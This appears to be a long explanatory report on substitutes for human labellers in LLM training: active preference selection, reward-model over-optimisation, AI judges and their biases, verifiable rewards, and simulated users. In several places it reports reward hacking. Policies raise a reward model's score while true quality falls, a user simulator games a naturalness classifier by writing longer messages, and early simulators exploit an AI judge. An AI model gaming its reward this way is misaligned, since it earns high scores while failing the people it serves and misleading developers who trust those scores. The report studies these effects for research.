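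The policy then has at least a 16% chance of staying at least half a point short of the best one for up to exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the highest score the algorithm considers possible and β is the weight of the KL penalty. If R is 1 and β is 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Always taking one response from the starting model can also fail, as in the earlier example, because the comparisons become one-sided.

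Li and Yan propose comparing a response from the newest policy with one from the version before it, and using the newest policy as the reference for the bonus. They prove that the total shortfall after T labels then grows no faster than T^((β+1)/(β+2)), ignoring other factors. With β at 0.1, halving the average shortfall per label takes about 4.3 times as many labels. The proof covers a small, fixed set of possible responses. Even in its simplest form, the bound grows with the square of the number of responses, so it can't predict how many labels a language model needs.

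An experiment with DEPO supports the advice to keep the comparison partner up to date. After three rounds, the average reward on general prompts was 0.21 when both responses came from the current policy, and −2.63 when one came from the previous policy and the other from the starting model. But the win rates were close, at 92.5% and 91.7%.

The DeepMind algorithm has no bonus of this kind, so the proof about VPO doesn't apply to it, but it can still miss good responses. If none of the 16 responses takes a better approach, no choice of pair will reveal that approach.

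### What happens with real labellers

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the DeepMind result with human raters. The closest evidence comes from *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), which tests several ways of learning a reward from comparisons in simulated robot and maze tasks. With labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, and none did better with active selection than with random pairs. The researchers suggest that the workers' preferences differed from one another in ways the reward models could not represent.

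The same could happen with language models, since much disagreement between labellers is a matter of taste. An ensemble may keep selecting pairs that divide people, at least until it has enough labels to predict an even split. Active selection could also make mistakes that labellers share more harmful, because each label has more influence when there are fewer labels.

People also take longer to judge some pairs than others, whereas a simulator does not. If the selected pairs took twice as long to judge as random ones, a tenfold saving in judgements would be only a fivefold saving in hours. But selection also avoids pairs like "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which take up a labeller's time and give the model nothing to learn.

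A direct test would be fairly cheap. A developer could train one policy online on 20,000 selected pairs and another on 20,000 random ones, then ask a separate group of people which policy's responses they prefer. At five minutes a judgement and $31 an hour, the 40,000 training labels would cost about $100,000.

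## Can AI judges and automatic checks replace human judgement?

Programs can check many maths answers and much code without a person, and AI judges produce preference labels for about a hundredth of the price of human labels, or less. But AI judges have become much better at recognising a correct answer than at predicting which of two answers people will prefer. Developers still need people to find where a judge goes wrong.

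### Why one set of labels runs out

The reward model was the first substitute for human judges. For each policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained, it scored more than 30 responses for every human label. Scoring more responses takes only computing power, but if a developer keeps training on one set of labels, the responses eventually get worse even as their scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

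In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when optimising against a reward model stops improving true quality. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a policy against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell.

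When a reward model picks the best of several responses, the gold score follows this formula:

R = d × (α − β·d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α is how fast quality improves at first, and β is how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. Quality peaks at α²/(4β), when d is α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking from more would give worse responses on average. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

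Random errors explain part of this. A response can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so picking the highest score tends to favour overrated responses. If the errors vary as much as quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. But Gao and colleagues prove that simple random errors would only slow the improvement, not reverse it. Something else must cause the fall, such as errors that grow as the policy writes text unlike anything people labelled.

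Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training for four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The KL penalty didn't raise the peak gold score. It had the same effect as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

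Over-optimisation also affects methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 judging quality. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

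The obvious remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new labels on the latest policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 7-billion-parameter model to supply the labels. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, and training the reward model on all the labels collected so far worked much better than using only the newest. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Policies that over-optimised early often failed to recover unless the next round restarted from the original model.

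The number of labels also limits how hard a developer should optimise. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When a reward model picks the best of n responses, the divergence is roughly the logarithm of n. By this rule, ten times as many labels justify choosing from about ten times as many responses.

### Written principles in place of labels

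A reward model has to work out what people want from thousands of choices. An AI judge, a language model that compares or scores responses, can follow written instructions instead. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this to train an Anthropic assistant to avoid harm:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, such as how to get into a neighbour's wifi.
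2. The researchers prompt the model to criticise its answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it. The model trains on the rewritten answers.
3. The new model writes two responses to each harmful request, and an AI judge picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. A reward model trains on those choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, and reinforcement learning continues as usual.

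Anthropic researchers replaced the tens of thousands of human labels for harm from an earlier project with about ten principles. Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant, trained with these principles, to ones trained on the human labels. This was partly because the earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so the earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. The comparison somewhat favoured the new assistant, because the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses.

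The method also shortens the training cycle, because a developer who wants different behaviour can rewrite a principle and generate new labels without waiting for people to judge new responses.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI labels with human labels. A large version of Google's PaLM 2 model explained which of two responses was better and then gave a probability for each. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. They then trained one policy on these labels and another on human labels, and asked people to evaluate both.

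| Human evaluation | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Replies rated harmless (64% for the starting model) | 88% | 76% |

The policy trained on AI labels was about as good as the one trained on human labels at summaries and helpful replies, and it was better at avoiding harm. Yet reward models trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately, at 74% on summaries against 79% for those trained on human labels. Combining both kinds of label for summaries was no better than using human labels alone.

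The judge matched human choices on summaries 78% of the time, which Lee and colleagues compare with the 73–77% agreement between people in the same dataset. That comparison favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the labeller had been confident. Smaller judges did much worse, with the smallest PaLM 2 model matching people 63% of the time. In 56% of pairs, that model chose the same position, first or second, even after the responses were swapped.

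### Simulated labellers with deliberate mistakes

Researchers also use AI judges to test training methods cheaply before trying them with people. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated labellers from different models and prompts, then reversed 25% of their choices at random. A thousand simulated labels cost $6, compared with $300 from crowdworkers. The ranking of 11 models and training methods was almost the same with simulated labels as with human ones.

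The random mistakes affected whether policies declined. Policies trained with human labels, or with the noisy simulated ones, improved and then got worse as optimisation continued. The researchers saw no decline with a single GPT-4 judge, which was far more consistent than people. A developer relying on that judge would have concluded that training could safely go on for longer. Gao and colleagues saw a decline even with noise-free labels, so noise isn't the only cause of over-optimisation. Still, tests with a perfectly consistent judge, like the one used for AERO, may make a method look safer than it would be with people.

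The noisy labellers were the most realistic, but training on them produced a worse policy than training on the single GPT-4 judge. People preferred the policy trained on human labels to a reference model 55% of the time. They preferred the policy trained with the GPT-4 judge 50% of the time and the one trained with the noisy labellers 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before any of this training. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend noisy labellers for comparing methods and a consistent judge for training a model that people will use.

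### How good AI judges were in 2026

In spring 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 AI judges across about 541,000 judgements for *Reliability without Validity*. One of their benchmarks, MT-Bench, records which of two responses human experts preferred. Another, JudgeBench, has pairs in which one response is objectively correct. The table shows results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Released | Matches people's preferences | Picks the correct response | Bias towards one position |
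|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83% | 67% | 4.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84% | 66% | 5.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 83% | 80% | 12.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 85% | 96% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 85% | 96% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 84% | 81% | 8.3 points |

In two years, the best AI judges went from picking the correct response two-thirds of the time to picking it almost always. Their agreement with people's preferences hardly changed in that time. A likely reason is that preferences depend partly on taste and chance, which a more capable judge can't predict.

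The 85% also overstates how well the judges predict preferences, because it leaves out pairs that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues prefer a measure called Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge scored 0.51 on people's preferences. Correcting for chance doesn't fully explain this low score, because 85% agreement on an even two-way choice would give a κ of 0.70. The κ figures probably include ties, which are hard for judges to predict. If wins for each side and ties were equally common, a κ of 0.51 would mean about 67% agreement.

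Agreement can also be much lower on everyday requests. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a Gemini judge matched the human choice in 68% of 155,577 comparisons from a public chatbot site, even with ties excluded. But people make errors when choosing, so even a perfect judge would not match every choice. It would match only 84% if the people were as accurate as InstructGPT's labellers.

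A judge can agree with people on most responses and still be useless when one answer is much more common than the other. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) gives the example of a judge that had to decide whether models described their own work faithfully. The judge called every response faithful, so it agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 responses but missed all three inaccurate ones.

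Knowing that a judge gives the same verdict each time doesn't help much either. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small model Qwen 3 8B were among the most repeatable judges that Norman and colleagues tested, yet they had the strongest bias towards the answer in one position. A developer can correct for this bias by running every comparison in both orders, which takes twice as many runs. Bias towards long answers was a serious problem in 2023 but was almost absent from all 21 judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour their own writing and text that resembles it.

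Detailed instructions make agreement much easier. In *SecRespond* (2026), three AI judges and a security expert used the same rubric to grade how well AI agents responded to cyberattacks. Their scores had a correlation of 0.96, and no judge noticeably favoured models from its own company. Only one expert took part, so other experts might have graded differently. But the result suggests that much of the disagreement on general preferences arises because asking which response is better is vague. Lambert describes how developers now use rubrics with AI judges to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer.

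AI judges are far cheaper than people. At April 2026 prices, the 21 judges cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens. Processing a 1,000-token comparison in both orders therefore costs between 0.03 cents and 1 cent, plus the cost of any reasoning the judge generates. A two-minute human comparison costs about $1.

The time saved can be even more useful. In the earlier example, 100 labellers needed 28 days to make 200,000 five-minute judgements. If an AI judge took ten seconds per judgement and a developer ran 1,000 copies at once, the same work would take about half an hour.

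### Sending the hard cases to people

Developers can also let an AI judge label most pairs and ask people about the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, found the pairs that needed a person by looking for labels that a reward model could not make sense of:

1. An AI judge labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. A program sorts the pairs by how much higher the reward model scores the labelled winner than the loser. A large gap suggests a correct label, while a small or negative one suggests a mistake.
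3. The program reverses the labels with the most negative gaps, and people label the next group of doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times for emphasis, and on the AI labels that look reliable. The process then starts again.

When people labelled 6% of the pairs in Anthropic's public chat comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from the AI judge's 74.7% to 89.6%. Labelling 7% of OpenAI's summary comparisons raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The chat result is surprisingly high, since Lee and colleagues reached only 72–76% on data from the same source using only human labels. The test pairs in the later study may have been easier.

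The researchers then used each set of labels to train a policy with DPO. The table shows how often each policy beat the starting model.

| Labels | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| AI, with people labelling 6–7% chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| AI, with people labelling 6–7% chosen by the method | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The mixed labels gave better policies than human labels alone, with about a fifteenth of the human work. Xu and colleagues think this is because the method also leaves out noisy pairs. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged which policies won, so those trained on mixed labels may partly have learned to give answers that AI judges rate highly. Selecting which pairs humans labelled clearly helped, as human labels on randomly chosen pairs gave much smaller gains.

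The method needs few rounds of waiting for people. Splitting the human work into several batches was better than doing it all at once, but very small batches brought no clear benefit, so the researchers recommend about two batches.

Mixed schemes work best when they correct errors that the judge makes consistently. More labels from the judge average out its random mistakes, but if it favours long answers more than people do, they only make the reward model more confident in the wrong preference. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's probability of choosing a response and people's.

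A small set of human labels can measure how much an AI judge's choices differ from people's. Suppose the judge picks the longer answer in 70% of 100,000 pairs. People label 1,000 of those pairs and pick the longer answer in 57% of them, while the judge picks it in 72% of the same 1,000. The judge overstates the preference for longer answers by 15 points, and subtracting that from 70% gives an estimate of 55% for the whole set. *ABC-Align* (2026) applies a correction of this general kind while training reward models, with human labels on 1–10% of pairs. Its tests include a real AI judge that disagreed with people mostly about style.

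### Letting a program check the answer

For tasks with a verifiable reward, such as maths problems with known solutions, no person or AI judge has to score the model's attempts. An automatic check can compare any number of attempts with the same solution and, unlike a reward model, it stays just as accurate however much the policy changes.

GRPO turns these checks into training signals. Each attempt at a problem scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and its signal is:

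(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

If two of eight attempts are correct, each correct one gets a signal of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

These advantages explain why verifiable rewards took people out of the training loop for much of maths and coding. People still have to supply the problems and the solutions or tests, but they do so before training starts, so they never hold it up. However, the reward is only as accurate as the check, and many tasks have no automatic check or depend on how a person replies partway through.

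### Which answers are worth checking?

Some problems can be checked in principle, but nobody has worked out the answer yet. A developer can then sample several answers from the model and treat the most common one as correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that training on these answers helps at first and then fails. When the most common answer is wrong, training makes it more common, so it is even more likely to be chosen in the next round.

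They tested which answers a person should supply to prevent this. For each problem, their measure compares the training signals produced by the model's vote with those produced by the true answer. The more these differ, the more useful a correction is.

Suppose the model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The vote rewards the answer 12.

| True answer | Distance between the signals |
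|---|---|
| 12, so the vote is right | 0 |
| 15, which two attempts found | 5.3 |
| 20, which no attempt found | 2.8 |

A person's answer helps most when some of the model's attempts are correct but more of them agree on a wrong answer. Training on the most common answer would then discourage the correct attempts. If no attempt is correct, the person's correction only removes a misleading training signal.

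A developer can't calculate this distance without already knowing the correct answer, so the researchers' method, CARE, predicts it. Two small networks take as input the spread of the answers, the length of the attempts and the model's internal activity. One predicts whether the vote is right, and the other predicts how useful a correction would be. The model trains on the votes that seem reliable, people answer the remaining problems where a correction would be most useful, and the method drops the rest.

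The scores below are averages on six sets of competition maths problems.

| Answers supplied for | Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No problems | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All problems | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

On the largest model, CARE achieved almost 90% of the benefit of having every answer. Answers to randomly chosen problems didn't help, because the model was still training on wrong votes for the other problems. Even when the researchers used the true distance to pick problems, the largest model scored only 39.5 if they kept all the other votes. Dropping doubtful problems therefore seems to matter as much as choosing good ones to check.

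Wang and colleagues took the answers from an existing set of maths problems, so they didn't measure how long people would have taken to supply them. The problems worth checking are ones the model usually gets wrong, and those are probably harder for people too.

### What people still have to do

Somebody has to decide what an AI judge should reward, because its instructions can determine whether it favours the 53-word answer about the gold necklace or the 356-word one. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues say they chose their principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and that a wider group of people should rewrite them. Lee and colleagues argue that in medicine, law and employment, carefully trained human experts should remain the standard.

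People also have to find the judge's mistakes, and rare mistakes take a lot of checking to find. If a judge misses a serious problem in 3% of responses, a person has to check about 100 random responses to have a 95% chance of finding such a mistake. If the judge misses one in only 1 of every 1,000 responses, the person has to check about 3,000. That would take 100 hours at two minutes per response, and would cost $180,000 at $60 per response, the cost of the doctor's comparison in the earlier example.

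Developers can reduce this work by running several judges and sending people the responses the judges disagree on. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different companies matched human judgements better than one large judge did. But models that learned from similar text can make the same mistakes, so people also need to check some of the responses that all the judges agree on.

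## Can simulated users replace people in conversation?

Simulated users can give an AI assistant useful practice, but the best results so far come from simulators trained on real people's messages. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), Suh, Raj and colleagues trained one assistant with such a simulator and another with an ordinary language model told to play the user. People preferred the first assistant to the untrained version 58% of the time, but preferred the second only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance.

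### Someone has to reply

People both judge the assistant's responses and, as users, reply to them. Suppose someone asks for help with a cover letter, and the assistant asks which job it is for. The question is useful only if the answer leads to a better letter, so a judge has to see the next few messages to score it. A recorded conversation can't supply those messages, because the user in the recording was replying to a different response.

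Reinforcement learning needs a large number of attempts, which makes it hard to have people write all the replies. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) gives this as its reason for using a user simulator, a model that plays the person. Researchers trained simpler dialogue systems this way before today's language models existed.

A model that judges well may still imitate users poorly. In *AutoSim* (2026), a language model ranked search systems in nearly the same order as official human assessors, with a correlation of up to 0.91. But when asked to play someone searching for information, it wrote 37.5 words per message, while real users wrote 12.8.

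Suh and colleagues trained their assistants in a loop:

1. A language model reads a real conversation and summarises what the user wanted, such as a shorter version of a text. This summary becomes the hidden goal.
2. The simulator sees the goal and writes the user's messages. The assistant sees only the conversation, so it has to work out the goal for itself.
3. The conversation stops when the simulator ends it, or after five exchanges. Five is enough for 91% of the real conversations.
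4. Two AI judges see the goal and the whole conversation, and each gives a score from 0 to 10. The reward is the average.
5. The assistant has five conversations from each starting point, and GRPO trains it on how their scores compare.

One training run took three days and used about 100,000 simulated conversations. When the same researchers tested their assistants with people, participants took a median of 78 seconds to write a message. At that speed, writing four replies in each of 100,000 conversations would take about 8,700 hours, or two weeks for the team of 100 labellers in the earlier example. The delay would be even longer in practice, because each of the run's 300 or so steps would have to wait for its slowest conversation.

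In reinforcement learning terms, the user is part of the environment. Each new message comes from a probability distribution:

P(next message | goal, conversation so far, assistant's latest response)

A simulator replaces the distribution of human messages with its own. Language models that play users tend to send cooperative, predictable messages, so the assistant gets little practice with users who leave out details, phrase things confusingly or lose patience. It may then respond badly to real people who do these things.

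### Changing only the simulator

Suh and colleagues kept the starting assistant, the judges and the training method the same, and changed only the simulator. They built four simulators from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Three role-played by following written instructions, and the fourth was fine-tuned on the users' side of 268,636 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models.

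They tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult requests from real conversations. The assistant writes the next response in each conversation, and AI judges check it against about 11 requirements. The last column comes from a separate study with people, which included only two of the trained assistants.

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met on WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant on WildBench | Wins against the untrained assistant with people |
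|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | | |
| Role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-player, with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% | |
| Role-player, with real opening messages and varied personalities | 57.7% | 61.3% | |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages, with real opening messages | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.1% |

In the human study, 283 participants worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Two assistants answered each message side by side, and the participant picked the better response. Participants made at least 450 of these choices for each pair of assistants. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the basic role-player 57.3% of the time.

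The role-player may still have helped slightly, since the 95% confidence interval for its 50.6% result runs from 46.5% to 54.9%. The conversation also continued from whichever response the participant preferred, so later messages built on both assistants' responses. The study therefore shows which assistant wrote better individual responses, but not which would have handled a whole conversation better.

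In the human study, the fine-tuned simulator also started from real opening messages, which can help by themselves, while the role-player did not. On WildBench, adding real openings to the role-player accounted for 3.0 of the 7.9 percentage points between the assistants trained with the two simulators. Fine-tuning probably explains most of the remaining difference, but people never tested an assistant trained with the role-player and real openings.

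The fine-tuned simulator helped most with open-ended work. Compared with the basic role-player, it raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 percentage points for creative writing and 10.2 for editing, but made no significant difference for maths or coding. This makes sense because the training rewarded the assistant for finding out what someone wanted, and people with a maths problem usually state that at the start.

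Making the role-player larger did not clearly help. Assistants trained with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter role-players based on a newer Qwen model met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, and neither did significantly better than the one trained with the older role-player. Larger fine-tuned simulators did help. Assistants trained with 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter simulators met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, with most of the gain coming from the step to 32 billion. A larger model can learn more about how people write when it is fine-tuned on real messages, whereas a larger role-player may only become more fluent.

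### When the assistant meets a different simulator

Suh and colleagues also had each assistant talk to simulators that were not used in its training. The scores below are from the judges used in training, rescaled to 0–100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the basic role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
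| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator, based on later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player showed a 20-point improvement when tested with the role-player, but people saw none, so a developer who used only that test would have been misled. When the assistant was tested with the fine-tuned simulators, the improvement was 12 points. Some of that may reflect learning what the judges like, which would help explain why people didn't notice it.

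A simpler method, which needed no simulated user, did nearly as well as the fine-tuned simulator. The researchers took real conversations, had the assistant write only the next response, and scored it with the same AI judges. The resulting assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements, against 61.5% for the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. WildBench favours the simpler method because it also tests a single response to a real conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher out of 100. People did not compare the two assistants, so the benefit of simulating whole conversations is still uncertain.

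All of these assistants were small, with 3 billion parameters in the main set and 1.5 billion in a second. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also found that learned simulators produced the best assistants on WildBench, but its assistants had only 1.5 billion parameters. A much stronger assistant may already cope with vague or impatient users, and would then gain less from training with a realistic simulator.

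### How simulated customers differ from real ones

The simulation gap is the difference between how simulated and real people behave or judge. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* using τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles requests from airline and shop customers. A language model normally plays the customer, but the researchers had 451 people play that role on 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

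They combined their measurements into a score called the User-Sim Index, which is the average of six numbers from 0 to 100. Four compare behaviour, one compares how often the agent succeeded, and one compares the ratings that customers gave afterwards. For each kind of behaviour, the score is:

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is how often the simulator did something, and H is how often people did it. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

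The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. Three separate groups of people who did the same tasks scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The formula compares average rates, so it can miss a lack of variety. For example, a simulator whose customers were all moderately polite could match a population in which some people are very polite and others are blunt.

Simulated customers differed from people in four ways:

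| Behaviour | People | Examples from simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Often brief, seldom polite | GPT-4o was polite about three times as often |
| Giving information | 2.6 details such as order numbers per message | UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave 4.8 |
| Expressing doubt | Unsure in 7.3% of messages | GPT-4o was unsure in 14.6%, UserLM-8B in 3.0% |
| Reacting to problems | Complained, and changed approach in 8.4% of messages | GPT-4o changed approach in 19.1%, and simulators in general accused the agent less often |

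The counts of reactions to problems are approximate because they come from matching words and patterns across all messages, including those where the agent had made no mistake.

These differences can make the agent's job easier. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people, but it completed more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A real customer might write only that they need help with a return, while a simulated one gives a name, an email address and an order number at once. The agent then doesn't have to ask for these details.

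The simulation gap also affects ratings. When GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as people, it rated the agent's human-likeness higher than they did by 55% of the scale, and its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the scale. This bias would be especially harmful in conversation training, because an assistant could earn a high reward while annoying the people it was talking to.

τ-bench's automatic check often disagreed with people about whether a conversation had succeeded. The check is a program that compares the final state of a database with the expected result. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the program marked as failures, and failed or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as successes. People may have missed some errors, since a customer can't see the database. But the program accepts only one outcome, and it doesn't measure whether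 the conversation was pleasant or efficient.

Zhou and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5 mini's simulated behaviour by describing their findings in its instructions. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score on a sample of 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

### Dialect and age

A simulator can match one group of people much better than another. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, so the average success rate was 50% when GPT-4o also played the customer.

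| Participants in the United States | Success rate with people | Average gap from simulated success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

The simulator's average almost exactly matched the result for speakers of Standard American English, so a developer relying on it would not have known that the agent was failing other customers more often. The difference between dialects grew with age. Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, though the latter group had only 22 people. The overall difference between dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

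Among participants aged 18–34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not significant. The simulator still matched young Indian participants less well than young American speakers of Standard American English. The average gap was 18.9 points for the Indian participants and 13.0 for the Americans.

The researchers also report that simulated users make hard tasks look harder than they are. People succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks that the simulated customer had never completed. Chance probably explains part of this, because each task's difficulty was estimated from only five simulated runs. If a task's true success rate were 20%, all five runs would fail about a third of the time. Chance can't explain the difference between dialects, since both groups did tasks from the same set.

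The choice of simulator also changes the agent's measured success rate. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Simulated users can also lead developers to focus on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The agent alone was responsible for 24.5% of the failures with people and 48.9% of those with simulated users. Most failures with people began with something the customer did, such as misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. An agent trained only with precise, obedient customers would get little practice at noticing and repairing such mistakes.

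### Training a model to write like a user

Developers normally train models to predict the assistant's replies, but a simulator can learn from real conversations by predicting the user's messages. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, trained two such models, the larger of which is UserLM-8B, on 343,951 conversations from WildChat. The models learned to predict the user's next message, or the end of the conversation, from a brief description of the user's goal and the conversation so far.

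Ordinary assistant models had trouble staying in the user's role. In one test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked for the answer. GPT-4o dropped the user role and suggested an answer about 61% of the time, compared with 6% for UserLM-8B. GPT-4o also hardly ever ended a conversation when it should have. It had been trained to be helpful and keep answering, which makes it harder to play someone who needs help. Naous and colleagues found that training a simulator from a base model worked better than training one from a model already trained as an assistant.

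GPT-4o then helped simulated users with maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. UserLM-8B's more realistic messages probably explain some of the drop. But it also gave the assistant less of the necessary information and often added requirements that were not part of the task, so some of the failures were caused by the simulator.

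This weakness helps explain why UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index, below many general-purpose models, even though Suh and colleagues got their best assistants from a similar fine-tuned simulator. The simulator has only a loose goal in an open conversation, but as a τ-bench customer it has to keep to detailed instructions about orders, dates and preferences. Small models trained on casual chats do this badly.

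Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, tried to combine realistic writing with accurate instruction-following. They fine-tuned a model on real users' messages, then trained it further with this reward:

quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the simulator has mentioned. Termination rewards the simulator for ending the conversation at the right time. Naturalness is a small classifier's estimate of whether a real person wrote the simulator's messages.

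The classifier has to keep learning too. When the researchers left it unchanged, the simulator got the maximum naturalness reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages in fewer turns. To prevent this reward hacking, they retrained the classifier every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations and on real ones.

The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the fine-tuned simulator from Suh and colleagues. A conversation counted as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the requirements and had messages that at least one of three detectors classified as possibly written by a person. GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions well but passed the naturalness test only 10.2% of the time. Simulators have improved a lot since May, but more than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations still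 failed a fairly lenient test.

### Rewarding replies that could pass for a real person's

Comparing a simulator's reply with what the user actually wrote is a poor test, because the same person could reasonably have written something else. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, therefore rewarded replies that were hard to tell from the real one. An AI judge saw the user's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated reply. It gave a score s from 1, if the real reply seemed much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the simulated reply did. The reward was:

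(min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

A reply that seemed as human as the real one scored 4 and earned a reward of 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earned 0.67, so the simulator gained nothing further by seeming much more human than the real person. Early versions without this limit learned to exploit the judge.

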